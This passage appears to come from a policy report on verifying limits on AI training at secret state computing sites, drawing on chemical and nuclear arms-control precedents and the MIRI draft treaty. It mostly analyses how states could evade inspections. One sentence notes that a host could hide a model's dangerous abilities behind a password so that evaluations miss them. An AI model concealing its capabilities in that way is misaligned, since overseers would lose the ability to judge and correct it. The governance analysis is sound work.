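The host country could remove the program names from the logs. The logs would still include the times and number of chips used, which could reveal a crisis as clearly as a power meter would. Inspectors would also have to trust that a job labeled "analysis" was analysis.

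Inspectors could also choose at random which days to examine. They might pick six days out of 30, and the host would show them the records for those days only, keeping the other 24 days secret. If a run used all 5,000 chips and touched three calendar days, the inspectors would have about a 50% chance of choosing at least one of them. But the host could make the run harder to recognize by spreading it over 23 days on a tenth of its chips. The inspectors would then almost certainly choose a day when the run was in progress, but the records would show only a tenth of the chips working on a job with an innocuous name.

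The host could also let one inspector read the complete logs in a closed room, without taking notes. The inspector would then tell the rest of the team only whether anything looked like prohibited training. Tucker gives a similar example from the chemical industry, in which one inspector walks through a pilot plant while the others wait at the door. Letting one inspector read the logs is probably the best of the offers, but that person could still memorize the dates of a few busy nights, and might work for an intelligence service.

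All these offers rely on records that the host wrote. After 84 hours the inspectors would know a lot about the site's hardware but little about how the host uses it, and a host that kept a second, false set of logs might well pass the inspection. Managed access therefore works much better for verifying a limit on the number of chips than a cap on training.

### Laws that let a state refuse

Managed access depends on the host letting inspectors in somewhere. The Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, which put the treaty into American law, allows the president to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if the inspection may threaten national security. A president who refused a valid challenge inspection would break the treaty, but the inspectors still would not get in. Other governments could easily pass the same law.

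If the owner of a private site does not agree to an inspection, American authorities need a criminal warrant, and if the site has several unwilling owners, they need a separate warrant for each, according to Tucker. This could delay entry to a secret cluster in rented space at a commercial data center, though it would not matter at a government base.

The United States also excludes some sites from nuclear inspections. Agreements called Additional Protocols give the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and access so that it can look for undeclared nuclear activities. The American protocol, which took effect in 2009, excludes any case in which the agency would gain access to activities of "direct national security significance", or to places and information associated with them. The United States decides which cases qualify. Countries without nuclear weapons can manage access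 under their own protocols, but they have no such exclusion.

The exclusion does little harm to nuclear verification. The Non-Proliferation Treaty allows the United States to have nuclear weapons, so inspectors do not need to establish that its military has none. A cap on AI training, however, would also apply to the military, and the same exclusion would exempt the sites that are hardest to check by other means. Congress gave the president a veto over chemical inspections, so it would probably want a veto over inspections of intelligence computers too. China would then surely claim the same right, and neither country could check the other's secret sites.

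### Lighter checks in the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would give secret sites lighter checks instead of an exemption. Article VII requires continuous on-site verification of chip use at all declared clusters. The methods may include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and on-chip mechanisms. Under Article VII(5), the treaty's technical body must adapt these methods to each cluster, based on how likely its owner is to use it for AI and how sensitive it is for national security. Sensitive sites might have more automated checks, less physical access for foreign inspectors, and tighter security when inspectors enter.

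The rule exists partly because a data center that used to train frontier models may need closer monitoring than others. It also allows less invasive checks, which would make the agreement easier for armed forces and intelligence agencies to accept. Scher and colleagues expect that these agencies may not want any monitoring, and that some of their computers will exceed the 16-chip limit although they have nothing to do with AI. The technical body would still have to verify that their sites were not doing prohibited work.

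Scher and colleagues worry that the agreement could suffer if countries see different rules for different sites as unfair. Smaller countries would have good reason to complain, since one whose only large cluster belonged to a university might have to host foreign inspectors permanently, while American and Chinese intelligence centers with far more chips might be monitored mostly by cameras and sensors. A government could also move commercial work onto a military base to get lighter checks. Negotiators could discourage this by capping the share of its chips that each state may place under the lighter rules, perhaps at 5%.

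A bigger weakness is that the automated equipment may not be good enough. Scher and colleagues think current remote monitoring technology probably has security flaws that would let a chip's owner bypass it. They say that for now, verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or switching the chips off, and they expect better on-chip mechanisms to take two to five more years to develop. Article VII(5) would therefore rely most on automated checks at the sites with the fewest inspectors to notice tampering, and some of those sites would belong to spy agencies that are very good at tampering.

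Article VII(3) of the draft requires the shutdown of chips that the technical body cannot verify, with no exception for sensitive sites. If the automated equipment proved inadequate, an intelligence service would have to admit more inspectors or stop using its chips.

The lighter checks also apply only to chip use. Under Article IV, anyone who plans a training run above 10^22 FLOP must give the technical body's staff supervised access to all the training code and data. The imaginary site would reach that threshold in 34 minutes. An intelligence service that wanted to train a model on intercepted messages would therefore have to let international staff see the messages. The draft requires access logs and protection against copying, and it forbids inspectors to take storage devices or data out of the building. Even with these safeguards, an intelligence service seems very unlikely to agree.

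In practice, Article IV would probably prevent all but very small training runs at secret sites. That might help verification, because checking that a site does no training is simpler than checking that its training stays below a limit.

### Who the inspectors should be

How much a host needs to hide depends on who is inspecting. The MIRI draft gives a large role to American and Chinese inspectors, who would approve larger training runs and serve as resident auditors in selected high-risk organizations. A government is most likely to believe its own people, but staff at each country's bases would have to treat every inspector from the other as a possible intelligence officer. Rival inspectors therefore suit tasks that reveal little, such as choosing which servers to open and watching technicians open them.

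The Chemical Weapons Convention uses neutral inspectors, and hosts can screen them in advance. Under Part II of the Verification Annex (US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site), the OPCW sends every member the names, nationalities and ranks of proposed inspectors, and members reply in writing whether they accept each one. Cooper notes that even the single observer from the state requesting an inspection worried negotiators who wanted to protect secrets.

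Neutral inspectors are less threatening than rivals, but they can still be a security risk, as the CIA's infiltration of the UN teams in Iraq showed. Finding enough of them with the right skills might also be difficult. During a mock inspection in Brazil, some inspectors spoke Spanish but none spoke Portuguese, and they understood only about 75% of what they heard, according to Tucker. An inspector at a Chinese military data center would need to read technical Chinese, understand AI clusters, and have the trust of both Washington and Beijing. The Belgian chemical plant worried that former inspectors would go to work for its competitors. AI companies would probably have the same worry, since many qualified inspectors would come from the industry and want to return to it.

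Domestic inspectors with security clearances could see almost everything, including logs and training data, and could question analysts, without revealing any of it to a foreign government. Scher and colleagues cite a precedent for continuous monitoring in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which places two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear power plant. But these inspectors enforce American law for an American agency. Beijing would have little reason to believe an American inspector's report that a Pentagon site was complying with a treaty, and Washington would have the same doubt about Chinese inspectors at Chinese sites.

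Cleared domestic inspectors are therefore best suited to limits set by national law. If Congress capped the armed forces' AI training, for example, cleared inspectors could check the imaginary site's complete records, and the host would not need to cover anything. The Pentagon, the CIA and the National Security Agency already have inspectors general with cleared staff, who report to Congress as well as to their agencies. But their independence has limits. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others.

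Domestic inspectors with security clearances could also support an international agreement. A president who signs a declaration about secret computing centers has to rely on what the agencies report, and these inspectors could find an undeclared cluster before a rival's satellites did. They could also work alongside foreign inspectors, who would choose which servers to check and when, while the domestic inspectors read the records. The foreign inspectors would know that nobody had influenced their choice, but they would still have to trust the domestic inspectors' account of what the records contained.

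## Counting, sealing and sampling: methods from the strategic arms treaties

At the end of the managed visit to the imaginary site, the inspectors had a good count of its servers but little idea of what the servers did. American and Soviet inspectors worked for years with similar knowledge of each other's missile bases. That was enough because their treaties limited the numbers of missiles, launchers and warheads, so each side could show how many weapons it had without showing how they worked.

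### The gate at Votkinsk

The INF treaty of 1987 banned a class of ground-launched missiles that included the Soviet SS-20. The plant at Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city, kept assembling the SS-25, which the treaty allowed. The two missiles had similar first stages and left the plant in similar canisters and railcars.

The INF Treaty stationed American inspectors at the gate of the Soviet plant at Votkinsk, not inside it. *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, a chapter of an official American history, explains that each side could keep up to 30 resident inspectors at one plant in the other's country, around the clock, for up to 13 years. In July 1988, 24 Americans began work at Votkinsk and 21 Soviet inspectors began work at a former rocket motor plant in Magna, Utah.

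The *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty* (State Department text) required the host to send every vehicle big enough to hold a banned missile, or its longest stage, through one gate with one road and one rail line. The host could keep two other exits, monitored by sensors. It had to declare each large shipment before the vehicle reached the gate, where inspectors could weigh and measure any vehicle. They had to let a vehicle go if it was too small or too light to hold a banned missile or that stage. If it held a permitted missile, they could scan the closed canister, and up to eight times a year they could have a canister opened to look at the missile.

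The scan had to distinguish the second stage of an SS-20, which was 2.87 meters long, from that of an SS-25, which was 3.07 meters long. The Americans brought an X-ray system called CargoScan for this, and the Soviets objected to its safety procedures and to the storage of its magnetic tapes. In March 1990, three railcars carrying missiles left the plant without a scan. The inspectors had one canister opened and checked the other two railcars by hand, and the US secretary of state protested. Experts from both sides then spent five days at Votkinsk agreeing on new procedures, and the system was running by the end of the month. The right to open canisters was a useful fallback, and an AI agreement would need a similar one in case a host refuses to let inspectors switch on their equipment.

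Inspections under the INF Treaty ended in 2001. The treaty ended in 2019, after the United States accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned cruise missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

### Data exchanges and inspections under START I

START I, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1991, limited long-range nuclear weapons without banning them, so inspectors had to check how many each side had. Each side first declared the number, types and locations of its missiles, launchers and bombers. Scher and colleagues add that a classified side agreement covered the coordinates and site diagrams.

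The treaty provided for 12 types of inspection, plus continuous monitoring at plants that assembled mobile missiles, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities*. In the first months, inspectors checked the original declarations. After that, three yearly quotas limited most of each side's short-notice visits.

| Inspection | Yearly quota | Purpose |
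|---|---|---|
| Data update and suspect site | 15 combined | Check the latest declared numbers, or look for secret missile assembly at sites on an agreed list |
| Warheads | 10 | Check that a missile carries no more warheads than the treaty assigns to its type |
| Formerly declared site | 3 | Check that a closed site has stayed closed |

Under START I, inspectors announced that they were coming but named the site only after they had landed. Even a "suspect site" had to be on the agreed list, so the treaty gave them no right to enter an undeclared base.

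Each mobile missile had a unique identifier, similar to a serial number. The State Department's *Notification Protocol* required the host to give the location, date and identifier when it reported a change in its mobile missiles. If inspectors then found a missile whose identifier was unlisted or belonged to a missile at another base, they had evidence of a violation.

START I let a host reject a proposed resident monitor for any reason, but a proposed short-term inspector only on specific grounds, such as a criminal conviction. The grounds were narrower for inspectors because they stayed for less time and moved around less, which made them a smaller espionage risk. Resident inspectors at a secret computing center would also pose a greater espionage risk than short-term visitors, but a host with an unlimited right of rejection could keep the post empty.

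### New START and its covered warheads

New START, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 warheads counted on them, and 800 launchers and bombers, deployed or not. It allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten were "Type One" visits to bases with deployed weapons, and eight were "Type Two" visits to places with only non-deployed ones, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). Both sides used all 18 in the first year.

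START I allowed 28 short-notice visits a year, but the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Verification of New START* notes that one Type One visit under New START accomplished as much as two visits under START I. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation adds that New START covered 35 sites, down from 70 under START I, and quotes Admiral Mullen's statement that there were "almost twice as many inspections per facility". This is true only if each Type One visit counts as two. If each counts as one, the number of visits allowed per site rose from 0.4 to about 0.5 a year.

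New START also dropped the permanent American post at Votkinsk. Instead, each side had to give 48 hours' notice before a solid-fueled missile left its factory, so that the other side's satellites could watch, according to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of New START Treaty Documents*.

According to the same analysis, START I assigned a fixed number of warheads to each type of missile, while New START counted the warheads actually on each one. Inspectors therefore had to look at the front end of a missile, whose details are secret. They chose a missile at the base, the host covered its warheads, and the inspectors counted the covered shapes. If the host said one of the objects was not a nuclear warhead, the inspectors could check it with a radiation detector. With ten Type One visits a year, they could check at most ten missiles a year. If one missile in ten had carried extra warheads, ten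 random checks would have had about a 65% chance of finding at least one such missile.

This system had stopped working before the treaty ended. Russia had not let American inspectors in since 2022, and after it declared the treaty suspended in February 2023 it also stopped sending the required notifications and data, according to the State Department's *2024 New START Treaty Implementation Report* (2025). Russia said it would still respect the treaty's main limits.

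New START expired in February 2026 (Associated Press, *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks*, 2026). Trump turned down Vladimir Putin's offer to keep to the treaty's limits while the two sides worked out a new agreement, and there are still no negotiations (Arms Control Association, *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). On November 19 Trump, Putin and Xi agreed in Shenzhen to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks. Their joint statement included no steps toward limits on arsenals (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026).

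The methods in the strategic arms treaties are precedents that the United States and Russia no longer use with each other. Russia stopped the inspections for political reasons, and better seals or counting rules would not have prevented that.

### A register of chips

Article V of the MIRI draft would apply START I's data exchange to chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to move every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared facilities and give the treaty's technical body a register of them. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. States would update it at least every 90 days.

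Inspectors would have many more items to count than in nuclear arms control. The imaginary site alone has 625 servers, almost as many as the 700 deployed missiles and bombers that New START allowed each side.

Serial numbers could also expose an intelligence service's purchasing network. If the service bought its chips through front companies, a rival could identify those companies by checking the serial numbers against the manufacturer's sales records. The host could instead give inspectors a cryptographic fingerprint of its list, a short code that would no longer match if any entry were changed. The host would then reveal only the entries that inspectors picked. This would protect the purchasing network, but the inspecting state could no longer search all the registers for a serial number that appears at two sites.

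The draft requires 14 days' notice before any chip moves, which is far stricter than New START's 48 hours, and it lets inspectors watch the transfer. A broken chip counts as a working one until the technical body certifies its destruction, and nobody may salvage its parts without permission. Armed forces should find this rule fairly easy to accept, because they often destroy equipment that has handled secrets.

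Routine repairs would be more awkward. If 5% of the site's chips failed each year, the host would replace about 250, or five a week, and each delivery would need two weeks' notice. Keeping a stock of registered spares inside the server hall, with a locked cage for the broken chips, would be simpler because nothing would have to pass the gate between inspections. The draft allows emergency transfers for safety or security, with notice as soon as practicable. A military could call almost any move an emergency, so negotiators should probably limit how many chips can move this way.

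### Seals, cameras and gates

A tamper-evident seal shows that someone has opened a container, though it cannot stop them. Good seals have a random pattern, such as reflective flakes set in clear resin. Inspectors photograph the pattern when they attach the seal and check it against the photograph on their next visit. At the imaginary site, they could put a seal across the lid of each server. These seals have no electronics, so they cannot record or transmit anything, and the host can examine samples of the same kind to make sure.

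Technicians would have to break seals to make repairs, perhaps several times a week, so a broken seal should lead inspectors to recount the chips in that server rather than treat it as proof of cheating. Seals are also less reliable at an intelligence site, because spy agencies have long practice in opening sealed things undetected.

Cameras could watch the hall between visits, but they would also film staff members' faces and show which nights they worked. The host could limit this by pointing one camera at the only door wide enough for a server and keeping the recordings on site in a box that opens only with both sides' keys. Inspectors would open the box only if they found a broken seal or a missing server.

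The Votkinsk method is hard to copy at the gate of a base. Inspectors at Votkinsk could ignore small vehicles because a missile doesn't fit in a car. An eight-chip server weighs more than 100 kilograms, so nobody could wheel 32 of them through a monitored door unnoticed. But a technician can remove individual chips and carry them out in a bag. Inspectors would have to search bags, which an intelligence service would strongly oppose. They would also have to check traffic in both directions, because a host might bring in undeclared chips as well as take out declared ones.

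The checks would reveal less if the gate were at the door of the server hall instead of the fence around the base, because inspectors would see mostly technicians and computer parts rather than every visitor and weapons delivery.

Gate monitoring seems better suited to chip factories. Article VI of the draft would have the technical body track new chips from fabrication to installation at a declared site, and would stop production wherever tracking was not feasible. Scher and colleagues cite the INF gates as a precedent, but note that a chip's abilities are harder to judge from the outside than a missile's. Inspectors would probably have to test samples from each batch. Monitors would be particularly useful at Chinese factories, whose chips do not appear in foreign sales records.

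### How many servers to open

Inspectors don't have to open every server to catch a large deception. Suppose the host has taken the chips out of 32 of the imaginary site's 625 servers, put dummy boards in their place, and moved the 256 chips to an undeclared building. At the rate used for the site earlier, those chips would take about 46 days to reach 10^24 FLOP:

10^24 ÷ (256 × 9.89 × 10^14) ≈ 3.9 million seconds ≈ 46 days.

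The inspectors open *n* servers at random, out of *N* in the hall, of which *k* are misdeclared. The chance that they find at least one is

P = 1 − C(*N* − *k*, *n*) / C(*N*, *n*),

where C(*N*, *n*) is the number of ways to choose *n* servers from *N*. The fraction is the chance that every server they open is honest. The first has a 593 in 625 chance of being honest, the second 592 in 624, and so on. For 20 servers, these chances multiply to about 0.34, so P is about 66%.

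The table also shows a smaller theft, in which the host takes the chips from only four servers. The times assume the same team and pace as in the managed visit.

| Servers opened | Time needed | Chance of finding at least one of 32 | Chance of finding at least one of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 hour 40 minutes | 66% | 12% |
| 40 | 3 hours 20 minutes | 89% | 23% |
| 55 | 4 hours 40 minutes | 95% | 31% |
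| 125 | 10 hours 40 minutes | over 99.9% | 59% |

Sampling gets more efficient as halls grow. If the host had emptied the same share of servers in a hall of 10,000, inspectors who opened 20 would still have about a 65% chance of finding at least one emptied server.

Sampling works badly against small thefts. The 32 chips from four servers would take a year to reach 10^24 FLOP, which is long enough for other evidence to turn up. But they would take only 37 days to reach 10^23 FLOP, the draft's ceiling for further training of an existing model.

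As in the British trials, the inspectors must make the choice themselves. They should also post people at the exits while they count, as the INF treaty allowed, so that nobody can move chips from a server they have checked to one they haven't.

The timing of visits matters as much as the size of the sample. A host could take the chips out of the 32 servers the day after it updated the register, finish the run in 46 days, and put them back well before the next update was due. New START allowed 18 visits a year to 35 sites, about one per site every two years. At that rate, the chance of a visit during a particular 46-day run is about 6%, and the inspectors would still have to pick one of the 32 servers. Seals would largely solve this problem, because a broken seal stays broken after the chips are returned.

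### Keeping AI chips away from secret sites

The previous methods all put foreigners near secret work. Housing the chips separately, as Harack and colleagues advise, would avoid much of that. START I had a similar rule that barred states from keeping intercontinental missiles at space-launch facilities, which made the missiles easier to monitor, as Scher and colleagues note.

At the imaginary site, the host could move the 5,000 chips to an ordinary building with its own fence, power supply and cooling, a few kilometers from the command post. An encrypted cable would connect the two. Inspectors could live beside the building, check the seals every week and open any server. The amount of traffic on the cable would still reveal busy nights unless the host kept it constant by sending meaningless data when the analysts were idle.

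Armed forces would have good reasons to object, because in a war a rival could bomb the building or cut the cable. The draft's 16-chip allowance would help a little, since the command post could keep two eight-chip servers for its most secret work. But if 100 posts did the same, they would hold 1,600 unmonitored chips, and if the military found a way to train one model across all of them, it could reach 10^24 FLOP in about a week. The draft forbids states to network such chips for joint work or rotate them between sites to defeat monitoring, but that rule would be very hard to check at a secret post.

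### Switching chips off

Inspectors can check a hall of switched-off chips without learning anything about its work. In a day or two, the imaginary site could carry out the shutdown that the MIRI draft requires for unverifiable chips. The host's technicians would first remove the storage drives, which hold the intelligence files and the models, and then cut the power, which would clear the chips' working memory. Inspectors would then compare serial numbers with the register, watch technicians disconnect the racks, and seal the circuit breakers and server lids.

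Once the chips are shut down, a meter on the hall's power supply should read close to zero all the time, so nobody could detect a crisis from its readings. Unlike the other methods in this section, shutdown enforces both a ban on AI agents and a cap on training, because chips without power can neither run agents nor train models.

A host that could not give up its AI analysis might agree to a partial shutdown. If it sealed 4,000 chips and kept 1,000 for its analysts, reaching 10^24 FLOP would take 12 days instead of 2.3.

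Sealed chips can also come back into use quickly. New START counted non-deployed launchers toward its limit of 800 so that neither side could suddenly deploy a large reserve, and an AI agreement should count sealed chips for the same reason. Seals can help detect a return to use but cannot prevent it. In 1994 North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium plants, and the IAEA monitored them with seals and cameras. In December 2002 North Korea removed the seals, disabled the cameras and expelled the inspectors, and the world knew within days.

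North Korea still needed months to extract its plutonium. The imaginary site could restart its chips and finish a prohibited run in 2.3 days, so checking the seals weekly would be too slow. The seals would need to alert the inspecting state immediately. The host could also give a neutral country parts that would be hard to replace quickly, such as the network switches that connect the servers. Without the switches, the chips could not easily train one large model together.

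### What a count leaves out

New START limited the number of warheads, so counting them checked the limit directly. A cap on training limits how chips are used, which counting them cannot show. The imaginary site could complete a prohibited training run over a long weekend, or run banned agents for years, with every serial number in the register, every seal intact and no hardware passing through the gate.

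Even when the chips are running, inspectors can use the count to estimate how much computation the host must account for. At 50% utilization, the site's 5,000 chips perform about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP a day, and the host would have to show that none of it went into forbidden work.

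## Measuring devices that give only a yes or a no

The host of the imaginary site could show that its chips did no forbidden work by opening its records, but it most needs to hide those records. Nuclear weapons experts have worked for more than half a century on a similar problem, how to confirm that a sealed container holds a warhead without learning how the warhead works. Their main answer is a machine that examines the secret object and shows inspectors only a green or a red light.

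### What is in the container?

The strategic arms treaties limited missiles, bombers and launchers, so a state could scrap a missile and put its warheads in storage. A treaty that required states to destroy warheads would need a way to check that each container delivered for dismantling held a real warhead. Otherwise a state could deliver fakes and keep the real ones in a secret reserve.

Inspectors can't open the container to check for a warhead because warhead designs are military secrets. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) notes a common view that Articles I and II of the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbid nuclear powers from revealing them. A rival that knew the design might also adjust its defenses to defeat the weapon.

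*Quantifying Privacy in Nuclear Warhead Authentication Protocols* (2018) requires any authentication method to accept real warheads, reject fakes and reveal no secrets. By then, fear of leaks had kept such methods out of practical use for more than fifty years. The secrecy requirement conflicts with the other two because an instrument precise enough to recognize a warhead usually records a lot about its design.

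### Inside an information barrier

An information barrier is a device that measures something secret and shows inspectors only an agreed result. The best-documented design came from the Trilateral Initiative, which the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) ran from 1996 to 2002. According to Shea's *The Trilateral Initiative*, the project sought a way for the two countries to place plutonium from weapons under permanent IAEA monitoring while the plutonium was still in secret forms.

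Langner, Hsue and colleagues (2001), in *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium*, describe the device that experts from the three parties specified. It answers three questions. Does the container hold plutonium? Is the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 below 0.1, as in weapons-grade material? Is there more plutonium than an agreed minimum? A measurement goes as follows:

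1. The host puts the closed container into a shielded chamber and shuts the door.
2. One detector records the energies of the gamma rays, which identify the types of plutonium. Another counts neutrons, which help to show the mass.
3. A very simple computer analyzes the data. It has no hard drive, its program sits on a memory chip that nobody can rewrite, and it keeps the secret data only in memory that goes blank without power.
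4. The computer compares each result with its threshold and turns it into a yes or a no.
5. The answers pass to a display outside through a circuit that carries signals in one direction only.

The operator can do little except press buttons to choose among four types of measurement, three of which only calibrate or check the machine. If anyone breaks into the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate "watchdog" circuit cuts the power and the data disappear.

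### One device, two suspicious governments

The host government must be sure that this machine leaks no secrets, and the inspecting government must be sure that its answers are correct. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* (2017) warns that hidden features in the electronics could pass secrets to the inspectors or make the machine accept fake warheads as real.

Each side's obvious safeguard creates a risk for the other. Inspectors could check the machine's answer against the raw data, but the raw data are secret. The host could build the machine itself and keep it locked up, but then it could program the machine to report compliance every time. Taking turns with the machine doesn't help, because whoever had it last could have altered it. Harack and colleagues conclude that the two sides may have to test such equipment together, in a building they both monitor.

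The Trilateral design gave the machine two modes. In open mode, inspectors could measure plutonium that was not secret and look at all the data. In secure mode, they saw only the yes-or-no answers. The measuring equipment was connected to the security switches only through the power supply, so it should have behaved the same way in both modes.

American experts built a first prototype and demonstrated it at Los Alamos in June 1999. A second, in the summer of 2000, tested six properties, including the plutonium's symmetry and age. It used a mass threshold of 500 grams because the United States had already declared that every American warhead core made with plutonium contains at least that much.

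At the second demonstration, the hosts first measured two ordinary plutonium samples in open mode in front of a Russian delegation. They then measured a component of a nuclear weapon in secure mode. Afterward the Russians picked one of the ordinary samples, and the hosts measured it again in secure mode so the delegation could compare the lights with the data it had already seen. This was a good test of consistency, but it could not rule out a trick that worked only on the weapon component.

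Both prototypes had a fault that matters for AI. They sometimes failed in secure mode but not in open mode, and secure mode gave no information about the cause. Langner and colleagues suggest letting the host read error codes privately through another one-way circuit. That would make repairs easier but give inspectors one more channel to worry about.

The American and Russian governments ended the Trilateral Initiative in 2002. *Results and Lessons from the Trilateral Initiative*, from VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, quotes Laura Rockwood's view that the initiative proved even classified material could be verified without exposing secrets. Specialists demonstrated a later prototype in 2009. The technical case looks fairly strong, but no government has had to rely on such a device when a rival had a real reason to cheat.

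### The British and Norwegian trials

Britain and Norway tried to solve the trust problem by jointly designing a device. According to Norway and the United Kingdom (2010), each country built one copy from ordinary commercial parts. A detector measured gamma rays, a green or red light showed the result, and the device then deleted its data. Both copies worked in a June 2009 exercise, but they tested for cobalt-60, a radioactive stand-in for plutonium in a mock bomb.

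The device consisted of modules that the host could exchange whenever the inspectors asked. If the host brings ten copies of a module, the inspectors can choose one for the measurement and take the other nine apart. If the host has altered one copy, there is a 10% chance that the inspectors will use it and a 90% chance that they will find it. The inspectors could not take away the module that had processed secret data, but they could examine all the others even after the measurement.

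The partners later adapted the device to plutonium. In autumn 2012 they tested it on samples of several hundred grams at Dounreay in Scotland, according to Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015). They then improved its accuracy and tested it in 2014 on internationally recognized standard samples to estimate how often it would give a wrong answer in a laboratory. It remained unclear how to interpret a red light in a real weapons plant.

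A 2010 exercise at Britain's Atomic Weapons Establishment exposed another weakness of these devices. Even a trustworthy one is of little use if inspectors don't understand the room it is used in. The hosts would not describe the containers or hand over plans of the building, so the Norwegian inspectors could not judge whether the hosts might fool the detector. They left without a workable inspection plan.

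### Comparing two warheads without a computer

The Trilateral device checked for agreed properties, so any container with enough weapons-grade plutonium would pass, whether or not the plutonium came from a warhead. A stricter test compares the object with a template, a warhead that inspectors already believe is real. In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston proposed doing this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

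In their method, a beam of neutrons passes through the warhead onto a grid of detectors. The number of neutrons that reach each detector depends on the material in their path, so the full pattern would reveal the design. Before the test, the host secretly preloads each detector with the number of counts needed to bring a genuine warhead's total to an agreed figure.

Suppose the agreed figure is 1,000. A real warhead lets 300 neutrons reach one detector and 700 reach another, so the host preloads them with 700 and 300. After the test, every detector reads about 1,000, give or take about 32 from random variation, so the readings don't reveal how many neutrons the warhead let through at each point. If a fake lets 500 neutrons reach the first detector, that detector reads about 1,200, far outside the random variation.

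A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match the fake. To prevent this, the host prepares two sets, and the inspectors decide at random which set goes with the template and which with the object under test. If the host has prepared one set for the fake, there is a 50% chance that the sets will be paired wrongly and the picture will not be flat. After five rounds, the host's chance of escaping detection is about 3%.

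The 2014 proposal relied on computer simulations. *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016) reports a laboratory test with metal objects in place of warheads. The detectors contained tiny droplets that turned into visible bubbles when neutrons struck them, so no electronics recorded the secret pattern. The experiment showed that the method could detect whether two objects were identical without revealing their shape or composition.

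Other groups have tried different ways of scrambling the measurement before anyone can read it. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (Engel and Danagoulian, 2019) showed that a similar idea is feasible with neutrons that particular isotopes absorb, which makes the test sensitive to both shape and isotopes.

The newest experiment, *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), uses analog circuits. Neutrons of different speeds reach the detector at different times, and the circuits measure only those that arrive in periods the two sides chose beforehand. The experiment rejected, with high confidence, depleted uranium substituted for highly enriched uranium. The two sides must also agree in advance on how long to measure and which statistical test to apply.

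*Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) points out that all these methods depend on a genuine template. If the template is a fake, an identical fake will match it. Inspectors could reduce this risk by taking the template from a deployed missile, since a state is unlikely to arm its missiles with fakes.

### A processor from 1975

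Another option is to build the measuring device from old electronics. *Vintage Electronics for Trusted Radiation Measurements and Verified Dismantlement of Nuclear Weapons* (2019), by Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser, describes a device they built around the 6502, a 1975 processor also used in the Apple II home computer. Nobody in 1975 could have known that the chip would be used to check warheads, so nobody had a reason to plant a back door in it.

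The 6502 is also simple enough to inspect, with about 3,500 transistors that are large enough to see under an ordinary microscope. A government might still slip altered copies into the supply today, but the two sides could buy many old chips from different sellers, choose some at random and take them apart.

An Nvidia H100 has 80 billion transistors, about 23 million times as many as a 6502. A 6502 could never analyze the work of an AI cluster, but it could do the final step of comparing one number with an agreed limit and switching on a light. A modern machine that could communicate with the outside only through such a chip could leak very little.

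### A data center that both sides trust

Harack and colleagues apply the information barrier to AI on a larger scale. They propose a small data center that the two states build, guard and monitor together, preferably in a neutral country. In normal operation, nothing would enter or leave without both states' consent. The inspecting state's tests would run on the host's secret records inside the data center, and only the result would come out.

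The scheme needs a link between the records and the work that the host's chips actually did. Equipment at the host's site would compute a cryptographic fingerprint of each record as the work happened and give the fingerprint to the inspecting state. The shared computers would later recompute the fingerprint from the full record to check that the host had not changed the record.

Harack and colleagues say the shared equipment and its software should be as open as possible. Both governments could read the code, and cash rewards could encourage outsiders to look for flaws. But the content of some tests should stay secret, because a host that knew the questions could train its model to pass them. A host might, for example, hide a model's dangerous abilities behind a password, so that ordinary tests would never trigger them.

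People could review the cases that software cannot decide. Microsoft and Huawei already let governments read sensitive source code in tightly controlled rooms. An assessor in the shared data center would see only what the host had agreed to show and would report only yes or no. Because assessors would remember what they saw, Harack and colleagues suggest banning them from working for AI companies or governments for some years afterward. They also mention isolating assessors for years, but think this would be unworkable in most cases.

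Zero-knowledge proofs for software might eventually make the shared building unnecessary. The host's own computer could generate a proof that it had followed the rules, and anyone could check the proof without seeing the data. In 2025, such proofs still required far too much computation for large-scale use.

Existing AI prototypes cover parts of this design. The demonstration by OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic did not have to withstand a hostile intelligence service, and Amodo's pilots and components are some way from a complete system. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a November paper with authors from both countries, says that the available mechanisms vary in maturity and need more research and testing. Its call for research that both countries trust seems right, since each side will be suspicious of a device the other develops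 alone.

### A question for the imaginary site

Suppose the host declares that it uses its 625 servers only to run finished models, never for training. Equipment at the site, described in the next section, records what each server did in every hour, which makes 450,000 records in a 30-day month. The host keeps the records and, at a fixed time each day, sends the inspecting state a 32-byte fingerprint of each new record. The month's fingerprints total about 14 megabytes.

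At the end of the month, the inspecting state picks 60 records at random. The host puts them on an encrypted disk, and couriers carry it to the shared data center. Couriers are safer than a network connection because a rival could intercept data sent over a network, store it, and decrypt it years later with a quantum computer.

| What goes in | Who provides it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| 60 hourly records | Host | Host only |
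| 60 fingerprints from the daily messages | Inspecting state | Both states |
| The checking program | Both states | Both states |

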